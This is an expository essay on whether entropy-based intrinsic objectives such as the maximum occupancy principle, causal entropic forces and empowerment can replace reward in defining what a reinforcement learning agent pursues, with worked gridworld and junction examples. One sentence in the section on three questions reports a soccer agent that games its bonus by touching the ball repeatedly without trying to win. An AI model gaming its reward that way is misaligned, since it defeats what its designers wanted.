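# Can entropy-based intrinsic objectives replace reward in defining what an artificial agent pursues?

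## Reward, entropy and the question at issue

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent (a program, a robot, or a model of an animal) can learn to act well by trial and error. In the standard set-up, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as it can over time. The reward function defines the goal, so the same learning method will produce a different agent if the designer changes that function.

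A reward function is hard to write. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dishwashing robot. Its engineer might reward clean, unbroken dishes per minute, then add extra reward for delicate glassware or heavy pots, and for low energy use and little noise. Each feature needs a weight, and the choice of weights is arbitrary. If the robot later moves to a student canteen with no delicate glassware, the engineer may want a different reward function when it is too late to change the original.

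A rival line of research gives the agent no task. Instead, the agent maximises a quantity it can compute from its own situation, such as how varied its future actions and states will be, or how much its actions affect what happens next. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulated agents of this kind fetch food and play something like hide-and-seek with a predator, without being rewarded for either. Could such an objective replace reward in defining what an agent pursues? Both sides argue in the same mathematical language, which needs explaining first.

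### States, policies and value

At each step of a Markov decision process, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. The environment determines this probability, which depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. If the process includes reward, each step also yields a number, the reward.

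Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through an example with five cells in a column. The top and bottom cells are absorbing states, which the agent can enter but never leave. The three cells between them are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the top. The agent can move up or down, and it receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and no reward otherwise.

A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now by $\gamma^k$. Murphy mentions that $\gamma$ can be read as the chance that the interaction continues for another step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ suits an agent that expects to last about ten steps. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from that state onward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy of always moving down, cell 3 has value 1, cell 2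 has value 0.9 and cell 1 has value 0.81.

Those three numbers follow from one another, and the Bellman equation states how:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward the agent expects plus the discounted value of the next state. Under the always-down policy, the value of cell 1 is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. Value depends on the policy as well as the state. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step can expect only about 0.38 from cell 2, because it wastes time and sometimes gets stuck at the top.

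To find the best policy, we replace the average over actions with a maximum. We start by guessing that every cell is worth 0, then apply the equation to all the cells repeatedly. The first pass gives cell 3 its value of 1, the second gives cell 2 its value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 1 its value of 0.81, after which the values stop changing.

The discount factor affects the agent's preferences as well as simplifying the sums. At $\gamma = 0$, only cell 3 has any value, so an agent in cell 2 has no reason to prefer either direction. At $\gamma = 1$, the agent in cell 2 is again indifferent, because it can always come back after going up and the delay doesn't reduce its return. It prefers the shorter route only when $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Murphy therefore treats $\gamma$ as the designer's choice, like the reward function, and an entropy objective with a discount factor requires the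 same choice.

### Entropy and mutual information

The best policy in the column is to always move down. More generally, every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that picks a single action in each state. Moreno-Bote and colleagues see this as evidence against reward maximization as a theory of animal behavior, because animals keep exploring and playing after they have eaten.

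Entropy puts a number on the variety that such a policy lacks. For a random quantity $X$ whose outcomes have probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits: heads carries only 0.15 bits of surprise and tails 3.32, and entropy is the average surprise. A two-headed coin has none. (Natural logarithms give the answer in nats; a fair coin has 0.69 of those.)

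A policy's entropy is defined in the same way. In each of the three middle cells, the coin-tossing policy has 1 bit of action entropy and the always-down policy has 0. In the two end cells every policy has 0, because only one action is available. Suppose an agent maximises the discounted entropy of its future actions and states, as the maximum occupancy principle proposes. The result of each move in the column is certain, so only action entropy counts, and the agent gets none after it reaches either end. It would therefore avoid the cell that gives a reward of 1 just as it avoids the dead end. This behaviour is sensible given the agent's objective, but it is never what the designer of the column intended.

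Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows it,

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'|A)$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, it carries $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If the friend ignores the coin and tosses another one, it carries nothing.

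The friend's calls have an entropy of 1 bit in all three cases, so a quantity can vary a great deal while carrying no information about its supposed cause. If the agent's action replaces the hidden coin and the resulting state replaces the call, mutual information measures the agent's control, which is how empowerment uses it. In a room where every move lands the agent on a random neighbouring square, the next state has high entropy but the agent has no control. The two measures also differ computationally. Moreno-Bote and colleagues point out that the entropy of a long path is the sum of the entropies of its parts, averaged over the points where they join, so it can be computed with a Bellman equation. Mutual information between a sequence of actions and a sequence of states does not generally add up this way.

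### Where a signal comes from, and what it depends on

Researchers call objectives of this kind intrinsic, but they define the word differently. Most often, they classify a reward as intrinsic or extrinsic by its source. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes extrinsic reward as an external incentive directly related to the task. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) places intrinsic reward inside the agent's learning algorithm and cautions that psychologists use the term differently.

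The source of a reward is an unreliable criterion for telling intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the "agent" in these models corresponds to the part of an animal that learns from reward, not to the whole animal, and that the nervous system generates the reward signals. On this view, every reward signal arises inside the organism, whether an external event or a thought triggers it. Curiosity, meanwhile, usually needs an object outside the organism. Barto concludes that motivation lies on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic, with no sharp boundary. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, also warn against equating "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who works hard at homework in the hope of a dream job has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic in the psychologist's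 sense because the child does the homework for the sake of something else.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead call a reward signal intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy or on the transition probabilities, and extrinsic if it depends on neither. In the column, the extrinsic reward for entering the bottom cell is 1 whatever the agent's policy. An intrinsic signal of $-\log_2 \pi(a|s)$, which rewards an action for being improbable under the agent's current policy, is 1 bit when the coin-tosser moves down and 0 when the agent that always goes down makes the same move with the same result.

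The source and dependence criteria classify hunger differently. Suppose an animal or robot receives more reward as its energy store returns to a set level. The signal originates inside the body, so by source it looks intrinsic. But it is a fixed function of the body's state, and changing the policy doesn't change the reward for a given energy level, so by dependence it is extrinsic. (Oudeyer and Kaplan reach the same conclusion on different grounds, treating the search for food to keep the metabolism in balance as a typical non-intrinsic motivation.) A more recent example comes from language model training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes the reward for a correct answer as extrinsic and the reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags as intrinsic, because the learner assigns the formatting reward to its own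 experience. Yet the formatting reward depends only on the text, not on how likely the model was to write it, so it would be extrinsic by the dependence criterion.

Dependence is the better criterion for this dispute because it separates entropy from an ordinary payoff without requiring a decision about where the agent's boundary lies. Its weakness is that its definition has changed. The later review by Moreno-Bote and colleagues defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends explicitly on the policy, and no longer mentions transition probabilities. This change matters for the state part of an entropy objective, which is a bonus for actions whose results are hard to predict. Such a bonus is intrinsic under the 2024 wording but seems not to be under the 2026 wording, because in a world with fixed probabilities the average bonus for each action in each state is a fixed number, just as an ordinary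 reward is.

### Fixed end, varying means

None of this settles what would count as success. To tell whether an agent without a task shows purpose, we need a test based on its behaviour. The most useful one comes from the psychologist William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), and it is whether something finds another route when the direct one is blocked. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds a way round. Likewise, air bubbles rising from the bottom of a pail of water lodge under an inverted jar, while a frog searches about, goes back down and comes up outside the rim.

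As a working test, behaviour is purposive if the agent still reaches the same end by another route when something blocks the first. The test can be applied without access to the agent's inner workings, and it works equally well for an agent in a gridworld and for a frog.

An agent can also pass the blocked-route test for the wrong reasons. One that wanders at random will eventually get round most walls, which matters here because the agents in question seek randomness. A fair test has to check whether they get round sooner, or more reliably, than a random walker. Simple physical systems can look purposive too. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, whose work *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses, treats goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor, a condition to which a system returns after a disturbance. A ball in a bowl meets that definition, but Heylighen excludes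 it by also requiring the system to be far from equilibrium, which means roughly that it needs a continuing supply of energy to stay as it is. The blocked-route test excludes many of the same systems more simply. If a ridge stands between the ball and the bottom of the bowl, the ball comes to rest against the ridge, as the bubbles do under the jar.

With real animals, the result can be hard to establish. In 1946 Edward Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food through a maze, then blocked the learned path and opened several new ones, and the rats took a shortcut. Psychologists took this as strong evidence that rats form a mental map of the maze. But Kim's *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* recounts that several later studies failed to reproduce the finding.

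*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related test to measure persistence. It has a language model build a tower of 15 blocks, knocks the tower down at a preset height, and records whether the model starts again or gives up. Another of its measures counts how many times a model repeats a measurement, but the paper acknowledges that language models can get stuck producing the same output, so a high count may reflect habit. Trying a different method is therefore better evidence of goal-directedness than repeating the same one.

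Even when an agent clearly passes a behavioural test for goal-directedness, it may be unclear which goal it is pursuing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that it is hard to use such tests to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. It is similarly hard to distinguish an agent's immediate goal from a further goal it serves. An agent that goes round an obstacle to reach food may be after the food itself, survival, or the variety of movement that only a fed agent can have, and its detour looks the same in each case.

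### Three questions in one

"Can an intrinsic objective replace reward?" runs together several things that people could reasonably answer differently.

Experiments can settle whether an intrinsic objective can produce purposive behaviour at all, using the blocked route and the random walker as the standard. Proponents of occupancy, empowerment and active inference all think it can, but they disagree about which quantity gives the most lifelike results. A defender of reward can agree that it can, and argue that the quantity is just another reward.

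Proponents of intrinsic objectives disagree about whether such an objective can define what an agent pursues without a designer choosing its ends. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that in their theory "the problem of defining a reward function vanishes". Active inference, by contrast, starts from a distribution over the states that the agent favours, and someone or something has to supply that distribution. Sceptics will ask who chose the discount factor, the list of available actions, and the states that count as death.

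The case for reward is most natural when the question is whether an objective can produce the ends that a particular person wants. Murphy introduces reward functions as the way users get the behaviour they want, and Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. But a reward function does not guarantee the behaviour its author wanted. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win.

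If an entropy-driven agent finds its way around a wall to food, that is evidence that an entropy objective can produce purposeful behavior. It is weaker evidence that nobody chose the agent's goals, because a designer made it need food. It is very little evidence that the agent would do a task people want done, such as washing dishes.

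## The maximum occupancy principle: reward as a means

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that food and safety matter only because they keep an agent able to act. Under their maximum occupancy principle (MOP), the agent's only goal is to maximise the discounted entropy of its future actions and states, and anything else it seeks is a means to that goal.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe behaviour in layers, with an unchanging entropy objective at the top. Below it, drives such as thirst come and go, and a drive produces goals, such as walking to one of two nearby wells. Drinking ends both the goal and the thirst, but the objective persists. They argue that having a permanent objective also prevents an endless regress in which each goal is explained by another. Reward theories usually reverse this order, treating reward as the objective and curiosity as a way to find more of it later. Both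 accounts predict that a thirsty animal will look for water. They disagree about an animal that is fed, watered and safe, because the entropy objective still leads it to vary its behaviour, while a simple reward theory gives it no reason to.

### Causal entropic forces

MOP has a precursor in physics. An entropic force is a push that comes from statistics and not from any attraction. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecular chains have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, extended this idea from present arrangements to whole futures. For a system that starts in state $x(0)$, they consider every path $x(t)$ it might take up to a time horizon $\tau$, and define the causal path entropy

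$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)|x(0)) \ln \Pr(x(t)|x(0))\, \mathcal{D}x(t)$$

This is ordinary entropy with an integral over paths in place of the sum over outcomes. Boltzmann's constant, $k_B$, gives it physical units, and $X$ labels the group of paths that share a starting state. The causal entropic force pushes the system from its present state $X_0$ in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

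$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c \nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

The "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. The force disappears if the horizon shrinks to zero or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic. It also disappears if the dynamics are the same everywhere, because no place then has more varied possible futures than any other.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the centre. In the second, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there, because the cart can most easily send the pole to any other angle from that position. The third was modelled on tool-use tests for chimpanzees and crows. A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed an object inside. The fourth was modelled on tests of animal cooperation. Two discs in separate compartments lined up and pushed down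 together on the handles of a string, which pulled an object within reach. The formula has no term for tools or partners. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies and the horizon was long enough, which for the pole meant longer than it takes to swing through a semicircle.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) applies the principle to groups and restates it as a claim about our ignorance, treating every available future path as equally probable. An agent is therefore more likely to make a choice now if that choice leaves more future paths open.

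Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula can't explain the simulations. If we break a path into short steps, its entropy is the sum of the average entropies of the steps. When the randomness is Gaussian noise, the entropy of each step depends only on the size of the noise. The simulations use noise of the same size everywhere, so every starting point has the same path entropy and the force is zero. Kappen points out that the walls in the examples don't change this, because they are elastic and a bounce reflects a path without changing its entropy. Walls that absorbed the particle would change it, because some paths would end early. Hidden variables might explain the results for the tool and cooperation puzzles, because the visible parts alone would no longer obey the step-by-step formula, but they would not explain the results for the particle or the pole.

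Kappen's argument leaves open what drove the simulated systems, but it shows that any theory of this kind needs some states to offer more entropy than others. MOP meets this requirement by letting the number of available actions vary from state to state, down to a single action for a dead agent.

Other critics objected to the scale of the claims. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called it "only partially true" that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths. Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis argued in *The New Yorker* that language, chess and stock trading rely on different principles. They compared the theory's promise to "a television set that walks your dog", in a passage reposted on the blog phymath999 (2014).

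*Stuck in the middle again* (Ball, 2013) took up their further complaint that the physics was made up, since real particles don't obviously behave this way. Ball defended the paper as a legitimate "what if" exercise, but thought a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up went much too far. The video claimed that the company's software could earn money trading stocks without instructions, and Ball could not tell whether the software had earned any outside a simulation. Davis told Ball that physicists may be attracted to a simple equation, while psychologists and AI researchers look for explanatory or computational power. The same disagreement could arise over MOP, because much of its appeal is that one short formula produces many behaviours.

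### What a MOP agent maximises

The upright pole shows a limitation of causal entropic forces as an account of lively behaviour. The force takes the system to a place with many options and then holds it there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues want an agent that uses its options, so they reward the variety that the agent actually produces along its path. Its return is

$$R = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \ln\Big(\pi(a_t|s_t)^{\alpha}\, p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)^{\beta}\Big)$$

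with $\alpha > 0$, $\beta \ge 0$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The logarithm turns the exponents into weights, so each step pays $-\alpha\ln\pi - \beta\ln p$. With both weights at 1, suppose an agent takes an action to which its policy gives probability 1/4, and the action lands it on one of two equally likely squares. It earns $\ln 4 + \ln 2$, or about 2.08 nats. An action that it was certain to take, with a certain result, earns nothing.

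The agent can't profit by repeating one rare action, because the action stops being rare as soon as the policy favours it. On average, the payment is an entropy:

$$h_t = \beta H(S'|s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(A|s_t)$$

The value of a state is the discounted sum of these average payments that the agent can expect from there onward:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_0 + \gamma h_1 + \gamma^2 h_2 + \dots\,\big|\,s_0=s\big]$$

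The $\alpha$ term measures how varied the agent's choices are, and the $\beta$ term measures how unpredictable their results are.

To justify entropy as the measure of occupancy, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues impose conditions on the gain $C(p)$ that an agent gets from a transition of probability $p$. The gain must fall as $p$ rises, so that rare transitions count for more, and it must vary smoothly. It must also be additive, meaning that the expected gain from a two-step path equals the expected gain from the first step plus the average expected gain from the second. They prove that only $C(p) = -k\ln p$, with $k$ positive, meets these conditions.

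Additivity is the main reason for using a logarithm. The simpler rule $C(p) = 1-p$ is smooth and rewards rarer outcomes more, but it is not additive. Under this rule, each toss of a fair coin gives a reward of 1/2, so two tosses give 1 in total. But any particular sequence of two tosses has probability 1/4, so treating the sequence as a single outcome gives only 3/4. With $-\log_2 p$, each toss gives 1 bit and the sequence gives 2 bits.

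The proof applies the additivity condition to two cases. If every step is certain, then $C(1) = C(1) + C(1)$, so a certain event gives no reward. If the agent takes a branch with probability $t$ and then one of $n$ equally likely continuations, then $C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n)$. Together with smoothness, this implies that $t\,C'(t)$ is the same constant for every $t$ between 0 and 1, and integrating gives a logarithm. The result also holds with discounting if we read $\gamma$ as the probability that the path continues for another step.

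If we assume that occupancy is what matters, the theorem determines how to measure it. It is not evidence that animals pursue occupancy or that robots should. It also covers only equal weights, where the intrinsic reward depends on the joint probability of an action and its result. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues introduce unequal weights as a generalisation, and most of their experiments use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. In a deterministic world, the choice of $\beta$ makes no difference.

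### The best policy

In each state the agent faces a trade-off. Choosing at random earns entropy now, but some actions lead to better futures than others. Let $q(a)$ be what an action is worth apart from the entropy of choosing it:

$$q(a) = \beta H(S'|s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V^*(s')$$

The agent has to pick the probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ that maximise the average of $q(a) - \alpha\ln\pi(a|s)$. With the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, the solution is

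$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{b}e^{q(b)/\alpha}}, \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha\ln\sum_{a}e^{q(a)/\alpha}$$

The policy is a softmax, which gives every available action some probability but favours the better ones exponentially. The value is a log-sum-exp. If $n$ actions are all worth $q$, the state is worth $q + \alpha\ln n$, where $\alpha\ln n$ is a bonus for having $n$ actions available. If one action is far better than the rest, the bonus almost vanishes.

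Ruling an action out completely lowers the value of the state, because it removes a positive term from the sum. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use this fact to prove that the softmax policy is optimal.

### A junction with three exits

Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a deterministic world, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. One exit leads to a room with 4 available actions, another to a room with 2, and a third to death. Once the agent enters a room, it cannot leave.

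Inside a room with $k$ actions, every action has the same future, so the agent chooses evenly among them and earns $\ln k$ at each step. The value of the room therefore satisfies $V = \ln k + \gamma V$, which gives

$$V = \frac{\ln k}{1-\gamma}$$

Death counts as a room with one action, so its value is 0. At the junction, the softmax gives each exit a weight of $e^{\gamma V}$, which simplifies to $k^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$. The exponent is 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

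| Exit | Value at γ = 0.5 | Probability at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Probability at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with 4 actions | 2.77 | 4/7 | 13.86 | 0.998 |
| Room with 2 actions | 1.39 | 2/7 | 6.93 | 0.002 |
| Death | 0 | 1/7 | 0 | 0.000004 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, each exit's weight equals the number of different nine-step action sequences the agent could carry out after taking it. This number is $4^9 = 262{,}144$ for the large room, 512 for the smaller room and one for death. The agent therefore chooses each exit with probability proportional to this number, and $\gamma$ determines how many steps are counted.

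An agent that seeks variety takes the same exit 998 times in a thousand because the junction itself offers little variety. Three exits can yield at most $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, and the agent collects it only once. Going to the large room is worth 12.48 nats at $\gamma = 0.9$, after discounting for the one-step delay, and death forfeits all of it. Choosing evenly among the exits gives an expected return of 7.34 nats. Always going to the large room gives 12.477, and the best policy gives 12.479, so randomness adds almost nothing here.

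At $\gamma = 0.5$, however, choosing evenly is worth more than always going to the large room (1.79 nats versus 1.39), despite a one-in-three chance of death. The best policy is worth 1.95 nats. A short-sighted agent of this kind will accept a serious risk of death to make one varied choice.

The agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ is nearly deterministic only at the junction. Once it is in the large room, it picks each of the 4 actions with probability 1/4 forever, because no action there reduces its future options. The same formula produces both behaviours. An agent low on energy faces a choice like the one at the junction, since most of its movements lead to starvation and only a few lead to food. It will head for the food almost without variation, then wander once it has eaten.

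The agent very strongly prefers survival, but it can still choose death. The softmax gives every available action a positive probability, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would choose death about once in every 263,000 visits to the junction.

The junction's values are easy to calculate because no action leaves a room. In most worlds the value of each state depends on the values of others, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find them by iteration. They define $z_i = e^{\gamma V(s_i)/\alpha}$ for each state $i$ and repeatedly apply

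$$z_i \leftarrow \left(\sum_k w_{ik}\, e^{\beta H_{ik}/\alpha}\prod_j z_j^{\,p_{ijk}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is 1 if action $k$ is available in state $i$ and 0 otherwise, $H_{ik}$ is the entropy of the action's result, and $p_{ijk}$ is the probability that it leads to state $j$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a starting guess of 1, the large room's weight goes to 2, then 2.83, then 3.36, and approaches 4. The smaller room's weight approaches 2, and the weight for death stays at 1. These limits are the weights that gave the probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If we start the large room's weight at 100 instead, it falls to 20, 8.9 and 6.0, and again approaches 4.

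The convergence proof follows the same pattern. Setting every $z$ to 1 gives every state an initial value of zero. The values then never fall, because entropy is never negative, and they are bounded, because a finite set of actions and states limits the entropy of each step, so they converge. Any other positive guess that differs from this one by a factor of at most $u$ stays within a factor $u^{\gamma^n}$ of this sequence after $n$ passes. Since that factor approaches 1, every positive starting point leads to the same solution.

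### Seeking unpredictable results

With $\beta$ above 0, the agent is also rewarded for results it can't predict. Suppose one action leads to either of two states with equal chance, another always leads to one state, and all of these states have the same value. At $\beta = 0$ the agent takes the two actions equally often. At $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it takes the uncertain one twice as often, because $e^{\ln 2} = 2$.

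As Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note, only the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ affects the optimal policy. Doubling both weights doubles every value but doesn't change the agent's choices. When $\beta$ is 0, the size of $\alpha$ has no effect on behaviour.

With a positive $\beta$, the agent may settle wherever its actions have random effects, as a person might sit in front of a television showing static. A longer horizon can counteract this if the randomness makes food harder to reach, as the gridworld experiments confirm. A negative $\beta$ favours predictable results instead, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe that case as an approximation to empowerment.

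### Food, safety and information as means

The designer of a MOP agent doesn't have to add a penalty for dying, because a dead agent produces no entropy.

This result depends on using the plain entropy of the policy. Some reinforcement learning methods instead use relative entropy, which measures how far a policy departs from a default one. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, the objective becomes the policy's entropy minus $\ln k$ in a state with $k$ actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent with this objective and no other reward can do no better than choose evenly everywhere. It then scores 0 in every state, alive or dead, so it has no reason to avoid death. At the junction it would take each exit with probability 1/3. A MOP agent's apparent survival instinct therefore comes from the number of actions in each state, which depends on how someone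 has counted them.

An MOP agent behaves differently from an agent rewarded only for surviving. The survival-reward agent receives 1 for each step it is alive and 0 otherwise. At the junction, it is indifferent between the two rooms because it lives forever in both. The MOP agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ chooses the larger room 512 times as often as the smaller.

The difference is sharper if we add an exit to a room with only one action, where the agent would live forever but never have a choice. The survival-reward agent values this room as highly as the others. The MOP agent, with $\beta = 0$, values it at 0, the same as death, because safety matters to it only as a means to action. Anyone who thinks a life without choices would still be worth something to the creature living it has a reason to reject the principle in this form.

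Food gets its value in the same way. Suppose an agent has 4 actions at every step until its energy runs out, uses 1 unit of energy per step, and discounts at $\gamma = 0.9$. It finds the only meal it will ever find, which contains 10 units. If it has 5 units left, the meal adds 5.3 nats to the value of its future. If it has 50 units left, the meal adds only 0.05 nats. The agent therefore values food more when it has less energy, although it has no reward for eating. In simulation, MOP agents with small energy stores also eat far more often than those with large ones. This pattern alone doesn't favour MOP over a survival reward, since the meal's value to a survival-reward agent would shrink in the same proportion. But unlike that agent, the MOP agent would prefer to spend its energy where it has more actions available.

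Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite several experiments as evidence that animals resemble such an agent. Rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a home cage with free food. Zebrafish keep moving when every location is equally rewarding and prey is nearby. Human adults continue to explore even as the returns diminish and the costs rise. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that animals only maximise food or comfort. They are weaker evidence for path entropy, because a preference for novelty or information could explain many of them. The same review also describes monkeys that gave up rewards for information that brought no reward, which fits an information-seeking theory better than it fits MOP.

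An agent can seek variety without seeking information, even in a very small world. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a five-state world in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works, while the alternatives reveal nothing about it. The paper gives action and state entropy equal weight, considers policies that depend only on the current state, and judges each policy by its return in the less favourable version of the world. Under every optimal MOP policy, the agent learns the fact with a probability of only 1/3. The objective rewards varied actions and unpredictable results, whether or not the agent learns anything from them.

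A MOP agent can still have a reason to gather information. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to worlds that the agent can only partly observe. The agent's state now includes a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden situation and is updated by Bayes' rule after every observation. The value is still a log-sum-exp and the policy is still a softmax. In the paper's test world, two opposite corners of a grid may or may not contain food, and the agent can find out only by going there. With $\beta$ set to 0, the agent gets no reward for the observation itself, but knowing where to find food lets it keep acting for longer. Whether it heads for food or explores depends on both its energy and its belief. Knowledge is therefore, like food, a means to keep acting, and when the agent's energy is high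 it has little to gain from checking whether a particular corner contains food.

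## Empowerment: control over the future as a universal utility

A MOP agent gains entropy by using its options, whereas empowerment, an older proposal, scores a situation by how much the agent could do from it, whether or not it ever does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, offered it as an alternative to the utility functions that engineers design afresh for each system. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared, and they don't need to imagine their whole lives with and without it to decide this.

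One wrong action can kill an animal, and populations are small compared with the number of ways an animal could behave, so a species can't evolve the right response to every situation through deaths alone. Klyubin and colleagues therefore suggest that animals would do better with a signal that rates their present situation before anything fatal happens. The signal should be local, so that the agent has to look only a few steps ahead, and universal, so that one definition works for any body in any world. A bacterium could use sugar concentration, a chimpanzee social rank and a person a bank balance. These signals have little in common except that higher values give the agent more options, such as more time to move somewhere better or a wider choice of mates. Players of the board game Othello use a similar rule when they prefer positions that leave them more legal moves.

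Counting moves is too crude in general, because two moves may have the same result and one move may have several possible results. The measure also depends on a choice about which results count as different, and Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent can sense. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the effect, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon might notice it. Once that choice is made, the agent's body and world determine its empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) calls empowerment a "universal utility" because calculating it requires the transition probabilities but no reward.

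Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, doubt that organisms measure empowerment directly, but suggest that evolution may have produced creatures that behave roughly as if they did. For artificial agents, the argument is that an agent in a highly empowered state is well placed for whatever goal comes up next. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal for a penalty because either side is within reach from there. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an empowerment maximiser won't seek out a goal state that itself has low empowerment.

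### The world as a communication channel

Suppose an agent in state $s$ chooses its next $n$ actions in advance and then carries them out. Its $n$-step empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_{t+n}\,|\,s)$$

where $S_{t+n}$ is the state it senses after the last action. Mutual information depends on how often the agent uses each sequence of actions, so the formula takes the maximum over every possible way of choosing among them. Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity, the most information that a channel can carry per use. Here the action sequences are the messages, the world is the telephone line, and the agent's own sensor is at the other end.

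The agent doesn't have to follow the distribution that achieves the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats that distribution as a way to score the state, not as a model of behaviour. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes empowerment as a measure of possibility.

If each action always has the same result in a given state, the starting state and the sequence of actions determine the final state. The agent's empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states it can reach, a maximum it attains by making those states equally likely. For example, an agent in a grid might be able to move north, south, east or west, or stay put, with a move into a wall leaving it where it was. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell.

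| Situation | Cells where the agent may end up | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Death | 1 | 0 bits |
| Room where moves have random effects | 13 | 0 bits |

In the last room, every action sends the agent to its own cell or one of the four neighbouring cells with equal probability. After two steps, the entropy of its position is 3.54 bits, almost as high as the 3.70 bits possible in the open grid. But knowing the actions doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0. Milder randomness lowers empowerment but doesn't eliminate it. If one move in five slips and lands on a random one of the five cells, one-step empowerment in the open grid falls from 2.32 bits to 1.37.

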